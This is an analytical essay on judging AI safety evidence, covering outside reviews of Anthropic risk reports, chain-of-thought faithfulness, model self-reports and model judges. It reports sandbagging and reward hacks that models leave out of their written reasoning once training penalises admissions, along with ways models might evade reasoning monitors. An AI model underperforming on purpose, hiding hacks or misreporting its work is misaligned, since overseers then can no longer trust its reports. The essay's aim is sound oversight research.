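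When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into the question again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible after all, and revised parts of the risk report. In the final version, Anthropic (2025) wrote that training had applied "some optimization pressure that likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in the reasoning of Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic added that internal miscommunications on the subject had come to light only because of METR's questions, and that it had moved away from this kind of pressure in newer models.

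Neither organisation's account suggests that Anthropic lied the first time, and the people who filled in the checklist apparently believed what they wrote. A reader who asked only whether Anthropic was honest would have accepted a wrong answer. The error came to light because METR asked what the statement was based on.

The correction weakened one of the report's main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had argued that a model with deceptive motives would need to think them through in writing, where someone would probably notice. METR replied that keeping quiet about a misaligned goal might not need any written reasoning, because training could make it a habit. It said the same about recognising a test. METR classed both points as significant issues and thought Anthropic overstated how far it could rule out a distorted alignment assessment.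 It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had shown no sign of such a problem.

Anthropic later found more errors of the same kind. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collects them ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the training reward in under 0.01% of episodes, near the end of training. It later reported that a separate error had done the same in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The second error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic's earlier disclosure about Opus 4.6 was incomplete.

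Redwood argues that a reviewer who inspected 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include no faulty episode is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. A developer's statement that it does not train against the reasoning is therefore worth much more if the developer also explains how it checked and how small an error that check could have found.

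Redwood grants that Anthropic reported the errors openly. It also grants that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety argument, so the episodes may be weak evidence of how carefully the company handles the parts it does rely on. Redwood thinks OpenAI has apparently avoided training against its models' reasoning, and notes that those models seem quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave. Outsiders can observe that willingness, which gives some independent support to what OpenAI told METR about GPT-5.

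### Reviewing what the public cannot read

Developers also remove passages from the reports they publish. In a redaction review, an outside party reads the full text and tells the public whether the cuts seem justified. For the 2025 report, Anthropic asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of the redacted text mattered to METR's disagreements.

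METR found the cuts small and clearly marked. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ across generations and the state of its internal research. Two of them did matter to METR's assessment: the estimates of training compute and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep these private but recommended a summary. The final report tells readers that METR, which is outside the company, received the compute estimate, though the public still can't check it.

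METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little effect on METR's conclusions.

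A redaction review covers only text that the developer wrote and then removed. Anthropic told METR many other things in private correspondence, and METR did not judge whether they belonged in the report. For example, Anthropic said that its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, had methodological problems. It added that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published results suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act unnoticed, and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. Both reactions seem right, but METR's readers could react the same way only because METR chose to mention the exchange.

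Even a report with no redactions can depend on hidden evidence. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to review, but it relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see.

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview that it would ask all internal and external reviewers of the unredacted text to comment on the redactions. However, outside review of its reports is not automatic. The blogger Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

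### Asking the staff

An employee survey should count as evidence from the developer, although it can look independent because it collects many people's opinions. The respondents work for the developer, which also writes the questions, chooses whom to ask and summarises the replies. Outsiders can still learn things from a good survey that they could not learn otherwise.

Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold for that capability. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software through which a model acts). None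 of the 16 believed it could, according to the company's sabotage report.

At first, three people had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR (2026) published its reviews of two versions of the sabotage report on 12 March. In the later one, it wrote that all five had changed their answers after the follow-up, and objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result.

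That was also wrong. METR then reviewed the automated-research section of the February risk report, where Anthropic had written that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had counted this person as a no because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, this miscounted a missing response as a negative one. After follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The mistake also stood in a METR document for a few weeks, because METR, an outside reviewer, had relied on Anthropic's account of its own survey.

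The miscount changed one answer in sixteen, but the survey's design was a bigger problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same option as one who thought it was 0.1%. Even if every employee surveyed had chosen that option, the risk could have been far above "very low", Anthropic's overall rating. Such a result also could not have supported the executive summary's statement that the model was "far from being able to fully automate" research.

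Some of the survey's wording may have biased staff towards reassuring answers. Its title included ASL-4, the company's name for a higher level of capability and safeguards, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the sample of only 16 to be minor issues.

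METR took the same view of the follow-ups. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk, so if someone had ticked "unlikely" after misreading the question, that mistake stayed in the count.

METR also doubted that staff can judge such questions well. In a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers, it had found that AI tools from early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer, although the programmers believed the tools were speeding them up. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, and the survey would have erred on the side of caution. METR claimed only that answers of this kind are poorly calibrated, and didn't claim to know the direction of the error.

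METR's remaining objections were to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument. Anthropic had also considered only full automation. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction.

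METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. METR was persuaded by its own test results and by months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field. Anthropic had also shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which helped but were not enough.

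The conclusion looks true but is poorly supported. When Anthropic released the model, it did not have the months of uneventful public use that can reassure a reader in spring. A company deciding whether to release a more dangerous model will not have that evidence either.

METR's suggested fixes would take little effort. Anthropic could add an answer option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people write any percentage. It could also survey more staff in neutral wording, and report how long each person had used the model and with what access. Anthropic was expected to correct the miscount, so METR published a second version of its review without that objection. METR recommends the original version, which describes the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

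### Results that nobody reports

A developer can mislead readers without saying anything false, by running several tests and publishing only the ones that went well. Suppose, for illustration, a dangerous model passes a safety test by luck 20% of the time and a safe model passes it 90% of the time. A pass is then 4.5 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, which is useful evidence, but that ratio overstates the evidence if the developer ran several such tests and published only the passes.

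Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests like this and reports only a pass. The dangerous model has an 80% chance of failing each test, so it fails all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and passes at least one about 67% of the time. The safe model almost always passes at least one.

| What happened | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
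|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran one test and the model passed | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| The developer ran five tests and the model passed at least one | More than 99.9% | 67% | About 1.5 |
| The developer ran five tests and the model passed all of them | 59% | 0.03% | About 1,800 |

The system card may contain the same sentence in both of the first two rows, "The model passed the test." The sentence's value as evidence falls from 4.5 in the first row to 1.5 in the second because the developer also ran four tests that the card does not mention. If the developer had reported passes on all five tests, the evidence would have been overwhelming, provided that the tests were independent.

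Selection of this kind can happen without bad faith. Staff may find a fault in a test only because a bad result made them look, as may have happened when OpenAI dropped two groups of monitoring tests after the GPT-5.4 results. Anthropic's follow-up with five of its 16 respondents had a similar effect, since only those who had given unwelcome answers got a chance to revise them.

A developer can reduce selective reporting by announcing in advance which tests will count and what result would change its mind. An outsider can help by asking whether any results were left out. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's GPT-5 results. This assurance is valuable because, if OpenAI had withheld a contradicting result it knew about, it would have made a false statement rather than merely an omission.

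A developer's statement that it has seen no concerning incidents is weak evidence if it keeps poor records, because it would then find few incidents whatever its models did. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers, if it wanted to use the absence of concerning incidents as evidence.

### Do safety cases bias the people who write them?

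A safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough, and its authors then assemble support for it. Critics of the format object that this invites confirmation bias, because authors with a conclusion to defend will search for supporting evidence, interpret ambiguous results favourably and stop looking once the argument seems complete. A risk report appears to avoid this, because its authors ask how large the risk is and could in principle answer that it is high.

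A risk report has the same problem as a safety case, because the same staff write it for the same company, usually about a model that the company has already released or wants to release. The difference between the two can be small. In the introduction to its 2025 report, Anthropic states that it will "argue that" its models "do not pose a significant risk" of sabotage, which is how a safety case would begin. The Opus 4.6 survey, with its table of capabilities that the company did not expect to see, was also evidence for a risk report.

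The reply seems mostly right, though the format has some effect. A risk report gives a level of risk, which can be revised. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". An author who only had to defend the claim "the system is safe enough" could have kept that claim without mentioning the change. But a safety case has to show which evidence each claim depends on, and METR found this unclear in Anthropic's 2025 report. METR asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently.

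Critical readers probably matter more than the choice of format. METR and an internal Anthropic team that stress-tests such arguments both reviewed the 2025 report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its text. Revisions to the Opus 4.6 report over three weeks removed two significant and six minor issues.

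A reviewer who responds to a developer's argument works largely with the risks and evidence that the developer selected. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that the organisation also analyse a developer's internal incidents, and study whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment and whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. METR would choose the questions from the start, though the developer would still have to supply the records.

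## When does a model's report about itself count as evidence?

METR had to ask OpenAI how it had trained GPT-5, because an outside tester cannot see the training. A tester can also question the model, which will answer at once and as often as the tester likes. Kristina Šekrst, of the University of Zagreb, notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that self-report is the easiest evidence about a model to collect and to cite. People are therefore likely to give it more weight than it deserves.

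### Behaviour, testimony and trace

In the imaginary sandbagging case, before a test, model M wrote that it should do its best. A safety team could use that sentence in three ways.

Evaluators can treat a model's statement about itself as behaviour. Anyone with the transcripts can confirm that the model wrote it, count how often the model writes such things and compare the counts under different conditions, without assuming that the statement is true. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it counted the runs in which Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test. Such a count is an ordinary observation, and its value as evidence depends on the quality of the test.

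M wrote that it should do its best, so the team could also treat the sentence as testimony and conclude that M did. Or the team could treat it as a trace of M's reasoning, meaning part of the process that led to M's answers. Testimony only has to be true, and can come at any time, even in an interview weeks later. A trace has to have affected M's answers, so the sentence doesn't explain them if M would have given the same answers without writing it.

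Only testimony and trace are self-report, because both depend on M describing itself accurately. Suppose a system card states that M wrote this kind of sentence in 98% of runs. That figure is evidence about sandbagging only if M writes such sentences less often when it is holding back, and even an accurate count can't establish that by itself.

### Two conditions for testimony

Šekrst takes two conditions for self-reports from the philosophy of language and testimony. The reference condition is that the "I" in a report must refer to the system that produces it. An actor in *Hamlet* who says she is Danish is not talking about herself. The causation condition is that the state described must help produce the report. If someone tells you it is raining, you have a reason to believe it, because the rain is part of why they spoke. A recording of the same sentence gives you no such reason, even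 if the speaker was sincere, because whether it is raining now had no effect on what was recorded.

The causation condition requires that a model's report about its own state would have been different if the state had been different and the question the same. It does not require the report to be accurate or the model to be reliable in general. If a model would write "I did not hold back" whether or not it held back, the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about whether it did.

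### Where the sentences come from

Šekrst studied two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers release the intermediate stages of training, which developers of frontier models do not. Both families first learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which is called pretraining. OLMo 2 then went through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its developers released the model after fine-tuning on example dialogues, after optimisation towards answers that raters prefer, and in its finished form.

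Šekrst put forty fixed items to 66 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from pretraining and to the three post-training stages, and collected about 90,000 continuations. Many of the items were versions of the same question, which was asked plainly, set in a story about a chatbot, or preceded by a statement that the model had no inner life. Šekrst also searched four bodies of training text for the phrases the models used about themselves.

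The pretrained models mostly failed the reference condition. Of 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia model, 62 contained a first-person description of the speaker as an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. OLMo 2, which was trained on text that included discussion of chatbots, did better, but 74% of its first-person AI descriptions came from the setting where it was asked to continue a story about an AI.

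The finished OLMo 2 model described itself as an AI, but its answer when asked whether it was conscious depended heavily on the wording of the question. The table gives the number of answers out of 25.

| Prompt | Claimed to be conscious | Denied it | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| The same question, with a one-word answer and no hedging | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 | 0 |

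When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the same model described a human's day 24 times out of 25, with birdsong and walks by the river. It spoke of itself as an AI in 33.8% of continuations with the hidden markers that open an assistant's turn, but in only 5.2% without them.

The searches of the training text show that the denials came from the example dialogues. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of Pythia's training data. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the closest available match to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues. OLMo 2 did not habitually make the denial after four trillion tokens of pretraining, but it did after training on about 0.65 billion tokens of chosen dialogues.

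The next stage, preference optimisation, could not have tied the denial to any inner state either. People or models compare two answers and choose the better one, with no access to what is happening inside the model. If the denial were false, the process would not detect the error, and the model would end up denying consciousness just as often. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no more admissible as evidence than trained affirmations. A chatbot's stated fear of being switched off and its assurance that it feels nothing are both products of its training.

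The largest model in the study had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than any frontier model, so the results do not settle what a frontier model's reports depend on. Some of the pattern does appear at larger scale, though. Šekrst cites a 2026 survey by DeTure that found trained denial to be a stable policy across 115 models from more than 25 providers. The conclusion about causation is also only that nobody has shown it. People too learn from others how to talk about their feelings, and their reports still depend on how they feel.

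Self-reports about consciousness are unusually hard to assess because nobody can check them, whereas testers can partly check a claim about sandbagging by changing the incentives and seeing whether the scores change. The point about selection still applies to safety documents. If developers train a model on sentences saying it would never deceive them, and it then writes one, that is poor evidence about whether it would deceive them, though it is good evidence about what was in the training data.

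Šekrst would exclude a model's trained statements about itself from the record, as a court excludes prejudicial evidence, on the grounds that readers will believe a first-person sentence more than they should. That seems too strict for a safety case. A developer can publish the model's answer, label it as a product of training, and give it almost no weight. Readers can then see whether the answer changes between versions of the model.

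### Experiments on introspection

The best evidence against dismissing self-reports comes from experiments in which researchers change something inside a model and check whether its self-report changes accordingly. According to Šekrst, Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and checked whether the model's self-report reflected the insertion. In Claude Opus models, it did so about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false positives. The report depended on the model's internal state, so the causation condition held, at least for this narrow task.

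At these rates, a model's report of an inserted concept is much stronger evidence than its silence. Suppose, for illustration, that false positives occur 1% of the time. A report is then 20 times as likely when a concept has been inserted as when none has. The model would be silent 80% of the time with a concept inserted and 99% of the time without one, so silence favours there being no concept by a ratio of only about 1.2.

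Berg and colleagues (2025) suppressed internal features linked to deception and role-play, and models' claims to have experiences rose almost to the maximum. Amplifying the features brought back the usual disclaimers. This could suggest that the models are role-playing or being deceptive when they deny having experiences. Šekrst objects that the models may be drawing on human self-description in their training text, which need not involve the deception features.

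Kim and colleagues (2026) added a pattern built from the difference between answers that affirmed consciousness and answers that denied it. Šekrst's objection is stronger here, because turning up a pattern built from reports will naturally change the reports without connecting them to anything else. A convincing experiment has to identify the internal state without relying on what the model writes about it. Lindsey's experiment does this, and Šekrst says the same of a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another inside a model.

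### Is it inconsistent to dismiss the testimony?

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people treat AI testimony inconsistently, an objection that doesn't depend on experimental results. It distinguishes an informant from a mere source of information, such as a thermometer, which we check for calibration but don't argue with. Most people treat chatbots as informants when they challenge an answer, accept a correction and rely on the result. But when the same system makes a claim about its inner states, they treat it as a mere source of information.

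Petruzella thinks people decide whether to take a model's self-report seriously based on its subject, regardless of the quality of the particular statement. They already accept some self-reports, such as "I'm uncertain about this", because these help users decide when to trust an answer. They dismiss reports of feeling, which might create moral obligations. Petruzella finds this boundary "suspiciously convenient", but concludes only that the reports deserve a fair evaluation, which might still end in very low confidence.

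One reply is that the two kinds of claim differ in how well we can check them. A user can look up the date of a battle, and the model's record on such questions gives some idea of how far to trust its next answer. Nobody has a comparable record for claims about feelings. Petruzella accepts this asymmetry but considers it less decisive than it first appears. It still seems a good enough reason to give the two kinds of claim different weight, and Šekrst's results strengthen it.

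The charge of inconsistency applies more strongly to a developer who quotes a model's calm answers about its goals as reassurance but attributes its alarming answers to role-play. Training shaped both sets of answers, so the developer needs some reason other than their content for believing only one. A simple safeguard is to decide before the interview how much each possible answer would count.

### Does the chain of thought show the reasoning?

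Chain of thought looks like better evidence than an interview, because the model writes it before it acts. Many researchers take it more or less at face value. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and found that 244 treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 did.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The most common way to test this is to add a hint to the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version. The experimenter gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then asks again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a randomly chosen option that the model did not pick. If the model switches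 to B, the hint probably changed its answer. The experimenter then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

A model's report about itself often does not count as evidence. The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes experiments from 2025 in which models switched to the hinted option significantly more often than to other options, and frequently left the hint out of their reasoning. If the omitted hint was that a professor favored B, a reader of the chain of thought would have seen an argument for B and no mention of the professor.

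When a model's chain of thought omits a hint that influenced its answer, the harsher interpretation is that the written argument rationalises a choice the model had already made. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these chains of thought are only incomplete. A model's computation runs in parallel across a large network, and a few sentences of prose cannot include everything that affected it. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they had room to write more.

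This is a fair defence of the models, but it is less reassuring in a safety case. A monitor that reads the chain of thought needs the fact that explains the behaviour, and if that fact is missing, it matters little whether the rest is faithful. A model can therefore appear faithful and still be hard to monitor. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes recent work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" for this reason, using the second term for whether a reader can pick up the important factors.

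Whether a model mentions something that influenced its answer may also depend on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If it never mentions a hint that isn't there, its silence is strong evidence that there was no harmful hint, with a likelihood ratio of about 18. For helpful hints the ratio is about 1.02, so silence is almost no evidence. A single faithfulness score would have hidden this difference. A shortcut that raises a model's score is arguably more like a helpful hint than a harmful one. If so, the model's silence would give a safety team little evidence that it took no shortcut.

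### Reasoning that the model has to write down

A model can follow a professor's suggestion without thinking in writing, so the hint tests may have examined chain of thought where it is least informative. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, then tested whether an automated monitor could tell from the reasoning that a model had used a clue. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that when a model needed chain of thought to use the clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell.

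This is more consistent with the hint results than it seems. A simple hint can affect an answer without appearing in the text, but a hint that takes several steps to decode has to appear there, because the model cannot do all the steps without writing them out. On this view, the chain of thought is good evidence about complicated plans and poor evidence about simple preferences or habits. It would probably reveal a scheme to copy the model's weights to another server, but it might not show a slight tendency to try less hard on biology questions.

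Later models are harder to test because a hint test can only use cases in which the model uses the hint. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints in its prompts "substantially less frequently" than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the company's existing tests less informative. The LessWrong post takes the more optimistic view that such tests still mostly work.

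METR's result also depends on the limits of what a model can do without writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a September 2026 report in The Information that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model operate outside the usual sequential thinking. The more reasoning a model can do that way, the less of it has to appear as text. METR's checklist has an item on this kind of unseen computation.

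A model may also be able to shape its reasoning text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current in October 2026 on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. The result weakens the argument that a clean chain of thought must be sincere because the model could not have controlled what it wrote, though it does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro ever hid anything.

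### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative even if nobody intends it to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks, solutions that score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google DeepMind gives the figures in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon itself.

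During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the words would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in the vocabulary is therefore much larger than the drop in openly discussed hacks. The model apparently still mentioned most of its hacks, but in fewer or milder words.

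The effect on silence as evidence was larger. Suppose again that a model never mentions a hack when it hasn't made one. At the start of training, a transcript with no mention of hacking was about nine times as likely from an honest solution as from a hack. By the end, it was less than three times as likely, even if the text was identical.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The comparison involves only two small runs, and outsiders do not have the transcripts, but a decline is what one would expect from a penalty on confessions. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

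Anthropic's accidental training on models' reasoning raises the same problem. Redwood Research points out that such an accident can make a model's reasoning look innocent, so people who see bad behaviour may wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Later models may also learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning if their developers train them on the earlier model's reasoning.

### Why admissions count for more than denials

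Innocent models will usually deny misconduct, but so will many guilty ones, so a denial is only weak evidence of innocence. An admission is stronger evidence of guilt, because a model that did nothing wrong seldom has a reason to confess. The invented figures below show how the weight of each depends on the circumstances. The fourth column shows how many times more likely an admission is if the model cheated than if it didn't, and the last column shows how many times more likely a denial is if the model didn't cheat than if it did.

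| Circumstances | A model that cheated admits it | A model that did not cheat "admits" it | Weight of an admission | Weight of a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | 40% | 2% | 20 | 1.6 |
| A leading question | 80% | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| A neutral question, after training that penalised admissions | 5% | 0.25% | 20 | 1.05 |

A model's admission is poor evidence if a leading question prompted it. OLMo 2 claimed to be conscious far more often when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, and a tester who pressed a model to stop hiding its cheating might get confessions in much the same way. But if a model keeps denying misconduct under a leading question, its denial is slightly better evidence than a denial in response to a neutral one.

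In the last row, admissions have become rare but each is as strong evidence as before, while a denial now provides almost no evidence. A developer that sees fewer admissions after a round of training therefore needs to know whether the training could have affected what the model admits. Training that rewards confessions, on the other hand, may lead a model to confess to things it did not do, which would make its admissions weaker evidence.

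A model has no reputation to protect, and the pressure on its reports comes from whatever its training rewarded, so the courtroom idea that people rarely speak against their own interest doesn't quite apply. An admission is usually easier to check than a denial because it names something specific, such as a file the model altered or a test it skipped.

Opus 5's reports in the 16 sandbagging cases combine an admission with a denial. By its own admission, the model could have scored higher, and the transcript may well show how. Its stated reason for passing up the points is flattering, and training encourages explanations of that sort. A reader can accept the admission with some confidence and still want other evidence for the stated reason.

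### What would make a self-report stronger

Knowing the training history helps most with statements that sound rehearsed. Šekrst could count how often a phrase appears in OLMo 2's example dialogues because they are public. Only the developer can do this for a frontier model, but it could publish the counts for the few sentences quoted in its safety argument. For chain of thought, it helps to know whether any penalty or reward was applied to the reasoning, in what share of training, and whether the training data included earlier models' reasoning.

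Stability across wording is easier to test, since anyone who can prompt the model can do it. Šekrst requires a report to stay the same when the framing changes but the question does not, even if the new framing assumes the opposite answer. If M is told that its logs prove it held back, and then that its logs prove it did not, its account should not change. OLMo 2 failed such a test. It denied consciousness in 58.8% of answers to plain questions about inner life, and in 92% when the prompt first stated that it had none. Passing would not be enough, because a developer can train a model to give the same answer every time.

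Agreement with internal measurements is the hardest to obtain and would add the most. For sandbagging, researchers could train a copy of M to underperform on command, find the internal pattern that accompanies this underperformance, and check whether M's reports change when they switch the pattern on and off while keeping the prompt fixed. They would have to identify the pattern from M's performance rather than its reports to avoid repeating the mistake that Šekrst sees in the consciousness experiments. This requires access to the model's weights, which few outside testers have.

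Accurate reports on one subject would not justify trusting a model's reports on every other. Lindsey's models sometimes detected a concept that a researcher had just inserted, which is a different task from knowing why they did badly on a test. People are poor at the second task too. Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people confidently explain their own behaviour in ways that cannot reflect its real causes. A developer that wants to rely on a model's account of its motives needs to validate the model's reports about motives specifically, using cases where the researchers already know the answer.

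## What is gained and lost when a second model does the judging?

Developers can examine a model's conduct instead of relying on the model's own account of it, but models now produce far more text than people can read. Developers therefore have other models read most of it. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and it can work as a grader, a monitor or an auditor.

A grader scores finished work against written criteria, as in the sandbagging check on Opus 5. A monitor reads what a model does during use or training and flags anything that looks wrong. It can only catch problems in the activity it reads, and when METR reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, covered 10% of activity. METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%.

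An automated auditor also decides what to test. It invents a scenario, plays the user or the surrounding software, and scores how the model being tested behaved. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 worked this way. The result depends on the scenarios the auditor chose, so the rate of misconduct in an audit does not show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

### From a transcript to a percentage

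Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a typical example of grading from that model's system card. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, covering the final version of the model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and for signs that the model had considered any of these.

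A check like this usually has seven steps, and people are closely involved in only some of them.

| Step | What happens | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Software draws transcripts from a larger set | Choose the tests, the model versions and the sample size |
| Formatting | Software turns each log into text for the judge, and may shorten it | Rarely compare the text with the full log |
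| Prompting | The judge receives the transcript, a definition of the misconduct and a scale | Write the definition and the scale |
| Scoring | The judge returns a score, often with a reason | Nothing |
| Flagging | Software counts every score above a cut-off as a flag | Choose the cut-off |
| Review | Staff read transcripts and decide whether the judge was right | Often read only the flagged ones |
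| Reporting | Software divides the flags by the number of transcripts | Write the sentence that the reader sees |

The cut-off for flagging a transcript can change the result as much as the model's behaviour does. The Opus 5 check used the lowest possible cut-off and flagged 2.1% of the transcripts, so a higher one could only have lowered that figure. Staff read the 18 flagged transcripts, which could reveal false alarms but not any sandbagging the grader had missed in the other 832.

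### What a judge is good for

Model judges are fast and cheap. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) used five models to look for unsafe behaviour in 5,219 records of AI agents at work. One of them, GLM-5.2, typically took 33 seconds per record and cost about 1.5 cents per verdict, or roughly $73 for its 4,927 valid verdicts. JEV, a specialised model, cost about a seventy-sixth as much, but it doesn't explain its verdicts, so a person checking one has no stated reasoning to examine.

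Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of judge bias, reports that two trained annotators compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only 66.5% of them. With a judge model, a developer can at least use the same prompt for every transcript and, if it keeps the same version of the judge, run it again on the next model.

### How often do judges agree with people?

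*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert human preferences, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 85% of the time. But on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, it scored only 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

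A raw agreement rate makes a judge look better than it is, whether the gap comes from chance agreement or from ties. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but ties probably account for part of it. The 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, and with two equally common answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

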